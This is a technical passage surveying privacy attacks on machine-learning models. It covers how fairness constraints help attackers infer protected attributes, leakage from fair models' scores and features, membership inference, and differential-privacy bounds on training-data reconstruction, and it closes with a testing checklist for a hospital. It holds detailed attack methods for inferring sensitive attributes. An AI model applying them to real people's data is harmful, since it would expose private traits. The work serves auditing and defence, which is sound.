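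The ExponentiatedGradient results are therefore the cleaner evidence for the correction. Ferry and colleagues could not vary ThresholdOptimizer's tolerance, but Fairlearn 0.13.0 added a setting that allows this for every condition except equalized odds. A new test could compare the two methods at the same tolerance.

### Hiding the constraint

A developer can't defend against this attack by keeping the fairness condition secret when the condition is a public legal standard, such as the US "80 percent rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Even if the condition is secret, the attacker can estimate it. Ferry and colleagues' attacker measures the model's unfairness on the attacker's own third of the data under each of the four conditions, picks the condition with the smallest violation, and uses that violation as τ.

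The table shows some of the results for the stronger attacker, again with ThresholdOptimizer.

| Data | True condition | Runs in which the attacker identified it | Accuracy, condition known | Accuracy, condition estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Statistical parity | 95% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Adult | Equal opportunity | 26% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Statistical parity | 100% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
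| ACSPublicCoverage | Equalized odds | 0% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| ACSIncome | Statistical parity | 80% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| ACSIncome | Equal opportunity | 73% | 68.9% | 70.0% |

The published text says that the attacker identified statistical parity on ACSIncome in all the experiments, but the paper's table gives 80%. Ferry's thesis resolves the conflict by attributing the 100% result to ACSPublicCoverage, where the attacker identified both statistical parity and predictive equality in every run. Slides that Ferry and colleagues presented in February 2023 also give 80% for ACSIncome.

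The attacker never identified equalized odds. The violation of equalized odds is the larger of the violations of predictive equality and equal opportunity, so it can't be the smallest of the four.

A wrong estimate of the fairness condition can still improve the correction, because the model's predictions only need to nearly satisfy the estimated condition, even if the developer didn't intend them to. When the developer enforced equal opportunity on Adult, the attacker chose predictive equality in 74% of runs. The model happened to approximately satisfy predictive equality, which covers more people. An estimate can also help when the developer allowed a large tolerance but the model turned out much fairer than required, because the attacker then measures a smaller τ.

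Keeping the fairness condition secret makes the attack's accuracy less predictable. For statistical parity on ACSIncome, the standard deviation across runs of the stronger attacker's accuracy rose from 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points when the attacker had to estimate the condition.

The attack also works when the developer did not impose a fairness constraint. In another experiment, the developer used CorrelationRemover, which removes correlations with the protected attribute from the other columns before ordinary training. On ACSIncome, the attacker always chose predictive equality, with an average τ of 0.056. The correction raised the stronger attacker's accuracy from 68.5% to 76.3%, but the weaker attacker's only from 69.0% to 70.4%. Ferry and colleagues don't explain this difference. They argue that differential privacy would not stop the correction, because the correction uses only group-level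 statistics.

### How much comes from the first guess

An attacker learns very little about individuals from a fairness condition alone. There are 1,022 ways to assign the ten people in the example to two groups without leaving either empty, and 250 of these satisfy exact parity. The condition gives the attacker about as much information as two yes-or-no answers, while identifying everyone's group would take ten. For 45,000 people, half with positive predictions, exact parity gives about as much information as eight answers.

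On ACSIncome, however, the correction under statistical parity gave the weaker attacker about 3,000 more correct guesses among 45,308 people. Eight yes-or-no answers can reveal a single bias that affects thousands of guesses in the same way, although they can't locate 3,000 separate mistakes.

The attackers' random forests may have had such a bias, because Ferry and colleagues trained them with a class-balanced loss, which gives more weight to mistakes about the smaller group. Suppose white people make up three quarters of a dataset, and 60 of the 100 people who share the same values in every known column are white. Guessing "white" for all 100 gets 60 right. A balanced loss counts each of the other 40 three times as much, so the forest predicts "not white" for all 100 and gets only 40 right. A correction that moves these people back to the larger group would raise accuracy by undoing the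 weighting, even if it added no information about any of them.

An attacker who wanted the highest plain accuracy could have trained the forest without this weighting. Ferry and colleagues do not report results for such a forest, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, or balanced accuracy. On ACSPublicCoverage, about 75% of people are outside the youngest quarter, so a corrected accuracy of 87.5% is clearly better than always guessing the larger group. On ACSIncome, always guessing "white" would match the best corrected result if about 76% of the people were white.

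The attackers also started with unusually good data. Their third of each dataset covered 15,000 to 45,000 people from the same population, all with known protected attributes. In the hospital test by Jayaraman and Evans, having less of this kind of data weakened both imputation and the best black-box attack. With 50 records instead of 5,000, the black-box attack's correct guesses among its top 100 candidates fell from 60 to 33.

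Ferry and colleagues did not vary the amount of data. Even their weaker attacker had the full third and lacked only the model's predictions when making the first guess. With less data, the first guess might violate the fairness condition more, so the correction would have to change more of it. But the confidence scores would also be less reliable, so more of the changes might be wrong.

A tester can separate the effect of the fairness condition from that of a biased first guess by also testing a correction that ignores fairness. This correction changes the least confident guesses until the group sizes match those in the attacker's own data. If it improves accuracy as much as the fairness correction does, knowing that the model is fair adds little.

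## Whether fair training raises or lowers attribute leakage

Fair training weakens the link between the protected attribute and the model's predictions, so an attacker who sees only predictions should learn less about the attribute from a fair model than from a biased one. The correction attack can still use a model's fairness to improve guesses of the attribute, because its attacker already has those guesses and knows that the model is fair.

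### One decision under statistical parity

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, consider an attacker who sees the model's prediction for a person but none of the person's other attributes. If the prediction is a yes or a no, the attacker has four possible rules. They can always guess group 1, always guess group 0, guess group 1 for everyone with a positive prediction, or do the reverse. The two constant guesses have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Guessing group 1 for positive predictions has a balanced accuracy of

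½[P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) + P(ŷ = 0 | a = 0)] = ½[1 + P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0)]

The reverse rule gives the same formula with the groups swapped. The attacker uses whichever rule works better, so

best balanced accuracy = ½(1 + parity gap)

The theorem limits attack accuracy to 65% when the parity gap is 0.3, and to 50% under exact parity. It holds for any model and any data, but the gap must be measured on the people under attack. A model that satisfies parity on its training data may still have a gap on new people.

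Equalized odds gives weaker protection. The lender in the earlier example satisfied it exactly while approving 60% of men and 45% of women, so guessing "male" for everyone approved and "female" for everyone rejected has a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that under equalized odds the attack does no better than chance only if both groups have the same actual rate of positive outcomes, or if the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes. The leak is limited, however, because the parity gap can't exceed the difference between the two groups' actual rates. In three of their datasets this difference was between 0.05 and 0.27, which caps the attack's balanced accuracy at 63.5%.

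Many models also return a score, such as a probability of repayment, which can leak a sensitive attribute even when approval rates are equal. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. Half the men score 0.6 and half 0.4, while half the women score 0.9 and half 0.1. The lender approves 50% of each group, but an attacker who knows these scores can infer everyone's sex. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that all attacks on scores do no better than chance if and only if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. One failed attack doesn't show that the distributions match, because a better attack might succeed.

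Yes-or-no decisions can also leak scores. ExponentiatedGradient picks one of its classifiers at random for each prediction, so an attacker who can repeat a query for the same person can estimate that person's probability of approval, which is a score.

### Tests of prediction-only attacks

Aalmoes and colleagues tested the theory on data about census income, criminal recidivism and use of medical services, and on face photographs, with sex and race as the protected attributes. Their attacker trains a second model to predict the attribute from the score, then chooses a cut-off that accounts for the imbalance between the groups. On the census data, using this cut-off instead of 0.5 raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 68% for sex and from 50% to 61% for race. The attacked models had no fairness constraint and did not use the protected attribute as an input.

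The researchers then trained fair models using either ExponentiatedGradient with statistical parity or adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against another network that tries to infer the protected attribute from the classifier's scores. Both methods brought the attacks' accuracy close to 50% on all four datasets. They also worked when the model was trained on Alabama's census data and the attacker's data came from other states. With ExponentiatedGradient, the model's own accuracy fell by about 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data.

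An earlier paper by the same researchers, *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022), reported less reassuring results. It proposed attribute inference as a way for developers to audit fair training. The auditor includes the protected attribute among the model's inputs to estimate the worst case. The researchers applied the same two fair-training methods to five datasets and varied the size of the smaller group. Leakage changed with the group's size but followed no consistent trend, even though the fair models met the 80 percent rule.

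The fairness conditions may explain the difference. The 80 percent rule allows a parity gap of up to 0.2, which occurs when the two groups' rates are 100% and 80%. A decision alone can then let an attacker infer the attribute with 60% accuracy, and scores can reveal more. The paper describes ExponentiatedGradient's constraint as depending on the true outcome, as equalized odds does, and the researchers later proved that equalized odds is not enough to prevent attribute leakage.

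Some of the attack scores in *DIKAIOS* are misleading. The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 80% for one version of the attack when it infers sex in the COMPAS data. Men make up 81% of that dataset, and the attack's precision of 82% and recall of 96% imply that it correctly identified only about a tenth of the women. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 53%, and the reported 80% matches its plain accuracy. The fairness audit used another version, whose scores are roughly consistent.

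### Internal features

A network can still represent the protected attribute internally when its predictions don't reveal it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with nine training images of one gender for every image of the other. Their fairness intervention, which blends examples from the two groups during training, reduced the equalized odds gap from 21.7 to 5.6 percentage points.

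They then tried to infer gender from the prediction scores and from the features that enter the network's fully connected layers. They repeated the test on two other face datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, with networks that predict race. The last column of the table shows results for an attacker who has the outputs of both the biased and the fair model.

| Images | Attacker sees | Biased model | Fair model | Both models |
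|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Predictions | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | Features | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace | Predictions | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| UTKFace | Features | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| FairFace | Predictions | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| FairFace | Features | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

In one passage, the researchers present the 83.4% and 82.9% as results for predictions, but their tables list them under features.

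An attack accuracy of 47.5% is no better protection than 50%, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 52.5% of the time. With VGG, a larger network, attack accuracy fell from 54.1% on the biased model to 45.2% on the fair one. Reversing the guesses on the fair model would give 54.8%, slightly more than on the biased one. Small differences near 50% are not very reliable, though. Another set of results for CelebA with the same nine-to-one imbalance gives 50.2% for the fair model.

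Fair training hardly changed the leak from features, probably because a network can make fair predictions without removing gender from its features. If the last layer receives one feature that measures the smile and another that encodes gender, it can give the gender feature a weight of zero. The prediction then doesn't depend on that feature, but anyone who can read the features can still learn gender from it.

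Someone who has the photograph can usually judge gender without the network. Features are a greater risk when a system shares them without the image, for example when a phone runs the first layers and sends their output to a server.

### Comparing a biased model with its fair replacement

Fair training tends to change scores differently in each group, so the change in a person's score can reveal the attribute even if the new score doesn't. For example, suppose the biased model gave two people scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the fair model gives both 0.7. If fair training lowered scores in the larger group and raised them in the smaller one, an attacker who compares the two models' scores can tell that the first person belongs to the larger group and the second to the smaller one.

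This is another case in which two releases reveal more together than separately. On CelebA, attackers who saw scores from both the biased model and the corrected one inferred gender with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 56.5% from the biased model alone. Tian and colleagues point out that an attacker could get both sets of scores by recording a service's answers over time as its developer corrects biases, or by reporting a bias to prompt a correction.

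The paper attributes the stronger attack to the difference in fairness between the versions, but its results only partly support this. When 95% of the training images were of one gender, fair training reduced the equalized odds gap by 21.8 percentage points, and the paired attack reached 79.4%. When the share was 70%, the gap fell by only 2.1 points, but the attack still reached 75.3%. The developer also trained the versions with different methods, which may account for part of the leak. A tester could check this by running the paired attack on two biased models trained with different methods.

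### Evidence from membership inference

Membership attacks can be used to test a related question, whether fair training makes a model depend more on particular records. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) used ExponentiatedGradient to train decision trees that satisfied equalized odds. Their attacker classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, set separately for each combination of protected attribute and true outcome.

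They found the largest increases in risk mostly in what they call unprivileged subgroups, where the ordinary model is less accurate than for people in the other group with the same outcome. An unprivileged subgroup can come from the larger group. In a law-school dataset, it was students from the larger racial group with a negative outcome, who made up 2.7% of the records. Fair training raised the attack's accuracy on them from 71.1% to 81.8%.

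The extra risk came from memorisation. The model's accuracy on this subgroup's training records rose from 43.4% to 54.3%, but on new records only from 10.8% to 11.8%. With shallower trees, which can't memorise as much, the attack's accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%. On synthetic data, Chang and Shokri instead made a trained model fair by adjusting its predictions. The attack's accuracy on the unprivileged subgroup then fell from 63.9% to 55%, because the adjustment made the model less accurate for the other group instead of fitting the unprivileged subgroup better.

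Later work found the opposite effect on average. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that fair training on CelebA reduced a membership attack's accuracy from 59.8% to 53.2%, because it lowered the network's confidence on most training images. When the attack used both the ordinary and the fair model, its accuracy reached 60.6%. But an average can hide a large increase for a small subgroup. In Chang and Shokri's law-school test, average attack accuracy, weighted by subgroup size, rose only from about 52.5% to 53.4%.

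Information about fairness might also help a membership attacker directly. In some forms of federated learning, clients report a fairness measure with each update so that the server can weight the updates accordingly. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, designed an attack that uses this number:

1. The attacker trains a generator of synthetic records with an adjustable fairness penalty, λ.
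2. The attacker sets λ so that models trained on the synthetic records should have the same fairness gap as the target. In the experiments, each increase of 1 in λ reduced the gap by about 0.4, so going from a gap of 0.3 to the target's 0.1 would take λ = 0.5.
3. The attacker trains imitation models on these records and uses their behaviour on members and non-members to train a membership attack.

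On the Adult census data, the attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 63% as the imitation models' equal opportunity gap approached the target's. This doesn't prove that knowing the reported gap caused the gain, because a higher λ also makes the synthetic records less realistic. If the target had no fairness constraint, λ = 0 should roughly match its gap, and an attacker who didn't know the gap would probably use that setting. The attack also can't imitate a target that is less fair than the attacker's own data.

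Fair training may also affect what an attacker can learn about the training population as a whole. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, Naidu (2026) took models trained on one demographic group and fine-tuned them on the other with an equalized odds penalty. On census income data, an attacker's advantage in telling which group a model was first trained on fell from about 15% to under 4%. Some of this reduction may come from training on both groups rather than from the penalty. Naidu also gives an upper bound on the attacker's advantage in terms of the equalized odds gap, but the proof compares one model's predictions on two populations. It doesn't cover the attacker's task, which is to distinguish between two models with different training histories.

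### Why knowing about fairness still helps

The earlier example of six loan applicants shows that a fair prediction can reveal nothing about an applicant's sex even though a statement about fairness reveals something. Exact parity puts one of the two women among the three approved applicants and the other among the three rejected. Each applicant therefore has a one-in-three chance of being a woman, whatever the decision, as the theorem implies.

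If the attacker learns that Ana, who was approved, is a woman, each of the other five applicants is equally likely to be the second woman without the fairness statement, but with it, the other two approved applicants must be men and each rejected applicant has a one-in-three chance of being the second woman. The correction attack similarly combines the fairness constraint with guesses about everyone at once. The theorem of Aalmoes and colleagues doesn't cover this attacker, who knows the other columns and a condition on the whole group.

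Aalmoes and colleagues object that developers are unlikely to reveal how they made a model fair, but Ferry and colleagues' attacker could often do nearly as well by estimating the fairness condition from similar data. A fair decision can also reveal the sensitive attribute to an attacker who knows the other columns, as in the earlier example of separate cut-offs for men and women.

Publishing an accurate figure for the fairness gap can help an attacker whether the gap is small or large. In the loan example, exact parity leaves 9 possible pairs of women, but a published gap of 0.75 would leave only 6, because either both women were approved or both were denied.

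## Choosing protections and testing a release

Many of the defences in earlier sections, such as pruning gradients or hiding a fairness condition, can fail once an attacker adapts to them. Differential privacy's guarantee holds however the attacker adapts, but the protection a given ε provides depends on what the attacker wants to recover and how much they already know about it.

### The limit on exact recovery

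*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the released model and every training record except one. Few real attackers know this much, but a limit on what this attacker can reconstruct also applies to attackers who know less.

Let κ be the highest probability that the attacker's prior gives to any candidate for the missing record. Now imagine that the developer had trained on an arbitrary substitute instead. The model would contain no information about the real record, so the attacker would guess it with probability at most κ. Under differential privacy, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with the real record as with the substitute. A correct guess is one such outcome, so

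P(exact recovery) ≤ e^ε κ

With ε = 8 and a prior of one in a million, the limit is about 0.3%.

For a binary attribute with an even prior, this formula gives more than 100% once ε exceeds 0.69, but a closer look at the two possible mistakes gives a better limit. Let p be the probability that the attacker guesses 1 when the truth is 1, and r the probability that they guess 0 when the truth is 0. Differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε(1 − r) and r ≤ e^ε(1 − p). Adding these and writing s for the average of p and r gives s ≤ e^ε(1 − s), so

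s ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

Balle and colleagues also cite an older result that the limit is e^ε/(N − 1 + e^ε) for any number N of equally likely values.

| Equally likely values | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one binary attribute) | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 (a four-digit code) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

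The last column shows how one setting can prevent record recovery but still allow attribute inference. At ε = 8, a release can multiply the odds of any candidate by up to 2,981. This raises odds of one to a million to a probability of at most about 0.3%, but it can raise even odds to over 99.9%. An attacker who already knows all but one column of someone's record also has only a few candidates to choose from, so recovering that record is no harder than inferring the missing attribute.

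The table assumes a definition of ε that compares datasets in which one person's data differ. Other definitions compare datasets with and without that person. Under those definitions, a general formula in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives 82% instead of 73% for a binary attribute at ε = 1. A tester should check which definition a developer used.

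### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train private neural networks with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The training program includes each record in a batch with probability q.
2. It computes each record's gradient separately and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
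4. It updates the parameters with the noisy sum.

With C = 1, clipping shortens the gradient (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). This preserves the gradient's direction, so clipping gives little protection by itself. Clipping is used to limit any one record's influence so that a known amount of noise can hide that influence.

In a model with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise has a length of about 1,000, while a clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. A search that tries to match the whole gradient is therefore unlikely to recover the record. But an attacker with a shortlist of candidate records can compute each candidate's gradient and measure how far the noisy gradient points in that direction. This test is more effective because the noise along any single direction is only about 1. Over T steps that all include the record, the signal grows in proportion to T and the noise in proportion to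 √T, so their ratio is at most √T/σ.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) built an attack based on this principle in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. They assume that the attacker sees every noisy gradient and can subtract the contributions of all the known records.

### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

The simple limit uses only ε. Balle and colleagues derived a tighter one from a more detailed measure of privacy loss. When every batch contains all the records, it is

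exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √(T/2σ²))²)

provided the first square root is larger than the second. Hayes and colleagues instead compare the distributions of the noisy gradients directly. In the same setting, their limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, 100 steps with σ = 5 give a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. This corresponds to ε of about 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

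| Prior | Simple limit | Balle and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | None | None | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | None | 99% | 76% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Hayes and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test their limit on the attack's success rate, retraining the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker had to pick the missing image from ten candidates, and its success rate came very close to the limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The classifier's accuracy at these settings was 62%, 89% and 91%, compared with 94% without privacy protection.

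They also found that ε alone does not determine the risk. With ε fixed at 4 and 100 training steps, an attacker's chance of picking the right image from ten was at most about 20% when each batch included 1% of the records, and at most about 35% when it included 99%. The attack they tested succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. A developer should therefore publish the sampling rate, noise level and number of steps along with ε.

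Attacks without a shortlist fail even at much weaker privacy settings. Gradient matching against DP-SGD began to work on MNIST only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 only between 1,000 and 10,000. Balle and colleagues' attack, which uses a neural network to turn the final model's parameters into an image, also failed at large values of ε. These attacks may have failed only because the attacker knew too little about the target.

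### What later work has changed

Kulynych and colleagues use one formula to calculate the risk of re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction. It allows about 20% less noise at the same calculated risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification task. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, a standard analysis gives an upper limit of more than 99 percentage points on an attribute inference attack's gain over its baseline. Balle and colleagues' method lowers this calculated limit to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues' formula lowers it to 52.

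For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put an attack's possible gain below 0.001 percentage points. But even without privacy protection, no attack could gain more than 0.01 points in plain accuracy, because guessing that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time.

The choice of κ can also make the limit too loose for rare records. Suppose half the records in a dataset are identical blank forms, and each of the others has a prior of one in a million. Then κ is 0.5, and the limit permits an attack that recovers rare records far more often than chance. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) addresses this by calculating the prior for the attacker's specific guess.

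For images, a lower limit on an attack's average error can be more useful than a limit on exact recovery. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate such a limit before training from the sampling rate, the noise level and a sample of similar data. On CelebA at ε = 16, any attack's root-mean-square pixel error must be at least 51% of the error from always submitting the average image. The classifier's accuracy was 96.1%, one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. An attack within this limit could still have about three quarters less squared error than the average image does, and because the limit is an average, it does not rule out near-perfect reconstructions of some people.

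*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that every attack fails when the privacy parameter is small compared with the attacker's uncertainty about the record. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a weaker guarantee that needs less noise. This guarantee limits reconstruction by attackers who already know that the record lies within a certain distance of a reference point.

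### What private forests cost in accuracy

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) adapts the earlier attack on random forests to forests with noisy counts. These forests use random splits that don't depend on the data, and add Laplace noise to each leaf's class counts. The attacker uses a solver to search for the dataset that makes the noise needed to produce those counts most probable.

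The table shows the share of binary attributes that the attack got wrong on COMPAS, with trees of depth 5. Random guesses in the right format got 21% wrong.

| ε | 5 trees | 10 trees | 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 6% | 5% | 7% |

More trees can protect the data because they share the total ε, so each tree's counts need more noise.

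Gorgé and colleagues report in their abstract that the only forests fully robust to the attack predicted no better than a constant answer. Their detailed results include a few exceptions, mostly forests with a single tree or with 20 to 30 trees, that resisted the attack and still predicted better than that. Most forests, however, either leaked data or did no better than a constant answer.

Two features of the test may make the trade-off look worse than it is in practice. First, the test compares the attack with random guessing, a weak baseline that the earlier forest tests also used. Under the definition of differential privacy that replaces a record, no attack at ε = 1 can be right more than 73% of the time about an attribute with two values that the attacker considers equally likely beforehand. The attack's accuracy of 84% or 85% must therefore come partly from uneven values within columns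 or relationships between columns, which public data might also reveal.

The second is the size of the training sets, which had only 100 records. With ten trees and ε = 1, the noise in each count has a typical size of 10, but a tree with 32 leaves has only about three records per leaf. With 10,000 records, the same tree would have about 310 records per leaf, and the noise in each count would be the same size. Larger datasets should therefore allow more accurate forests at the same ε.

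### Can differential privacy stop a fairness-based correction?

Ferry and colleagues say that differential privacy would not stop their correction attack. Whether they are right depends on whether the privacy guarantee covers the fairness statement as well as the model.

Announcing that a model is exactly fair can reveal a person's sensitive attribute, even if the developer trained the model with differential privacy. Suppose six people apply for a loan and the lender approves three, including Ana. An attacker knows everyone's sex except Ana's. The other five applicants are four men and one woman, whom the lender rejected. If the lender announces exact statistical parity, Ana must be a woman, because otherwise the approval rates would be 0% for women and 60% for men. The announcement would be false if Ana were a man, so it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, however much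 noise the developer added during training.

The lender could instead publish noisy counts of the women among approved and rejected applicants. Changing one person's sex changes one of these counts by 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count gives ε-differential privacy. If training used ε = 1 and the counts use ε = 0.1, the total ε is 1.1. Any attack that combines the two releases, including the correction, can correctly guess an attribute with two equally likely values at most 75% of the time.

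The correction may still work almost as well as before. At ε = 0.1, each count is off by about 10 people, which hardly affects the approval rate in a group of 15,000. But an attacker with accurate, independent probabilities for everyone could gain at most 2.5 percentage points from these counts. A gain of nearly 5 points, like the stronger attacker's on ACSIncome, would have to come partly from fixing errors in the first guess. Privacy noise can therefore leave the correction useful, as Ferry and colleagues say, but it does limit what the statement reveals about each person.

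They also cite proofs that differential privacy is incompatible with strict fairness. The reason is easiest to see when δ = 0. If training could produce a model from one dataset, it could also produce that model from any other, because changing one record at a time turns the first dataset into the second. So if training always produces a model that is fair on its own data, that model must be fair on every possible dataset. Only a model that treats everyone alike meets this requirement, because a model that approves one kind of applicant and rejects another is unfair on a dataset in which all the men are of the first kind and all the women are of the second.

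The same argument rules out a guarantee of any tolerance τ below 1, but not training that meets the tolerance with high probability. A developer can combine such training with a noisy fairness figure, as Attribute-Conceal does for repeated queries.

### Testing a release

A test of a training pipeline can follow this order:

1. List everything that leaves the organisation, including updates, old versions and fairness statements, and who can see each item.
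2. State what the attacker already knows, and turn it into a prior for whole records and for each private attribute.
3. Choose an attack that uses each release, and combine releases that the same person can see.
4. Run a baseline that uses the same public data but not the release, and run the attack on people outside the training set.
5. Repeat the test at several strengths of protection, and measure the model's accuracy each time.
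6. Report the results for the most exposed records as well as the average.

A hypothetical hospital trains a neural network to predict readmissions from 20,000 patients' records. It trains the network jointly with four other hospitals through a central server, retrains it every three months and removes the records of patients who ask. One private column records whether a patient has a disability, and 10% of patients do.

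| Release | Who sees it | Attack to run |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from each round | The server | Division and peeling, then gradient matching |
| Current weights | Partner clinics | The stationarity attack, after checking how well the true data satisfy its equation |
| Previous weights | Partner clinics | A search based on the difference between versions |
| Predictions, and a statement that the parity gap for disability is at most 0.05 | Clinics and auditors | Attribute inference, then the fairness correction |

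The ε of successive versions adds up. If each quarterly version has ε = 2, the total is 8 for a patient whose record is in all four. A colleague who knows everything about the patient except the disability might start with a 10% probability that the patient has it. One version could raise this to at most 45%, and four could raise it to at most 99.7%. These limits apply to the server only if the hospital adds the noise before it sends the gradients. The hospital would also have to add noise to the fairness statement and count its ε in the total.

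If the gradients are noisy, the tester should use the shortlist attack instead of exact division. With secure aggregation, the tester should use the sum that the server receives.

Suppose a baseline predictor trained on public data lists the 100 patients most likely to have a disability and gets 30 right. The attack gets 55 right among training patients and 50 right among similar patients outside the training set. The model therefore gives the attacker 25 extra correct guesses among training patients, but only 5 of them depend on those patients' own records. Differential privacy limits how much those records can help the attacker. To reduce the other 20, the hospital would have to release less, for example by giving risk bands instead of exact scores.

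The hospital can then train versions with no noise and with ε = 8, 2 and 0.5, and record each version's readmission accuracy and the attack's success against it. It should also check that the noise works as intended. Before a test run, it can set the disability column by coin toss in some test records and then try to recover those values. At ε = 2, the attack should get at most 88% of them right on average. A clearly higher rate would mean the code or the calculation of ε is wrong.

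*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) found that choosing the noise by an attack's average advantage could help attackers who make only their most confident guesses. The hospital should therefore repeat training and record how often the attack is right about each patient. Over ten runs, if each guess has an even chance of being right, about 20 of the 20,000 patients will have ten correct guesses by luck. So the hospital should retest the patients who look most exposed on new runs before it reports how many are at risk and whether they share an unusual diagnosis or belong to a small group.
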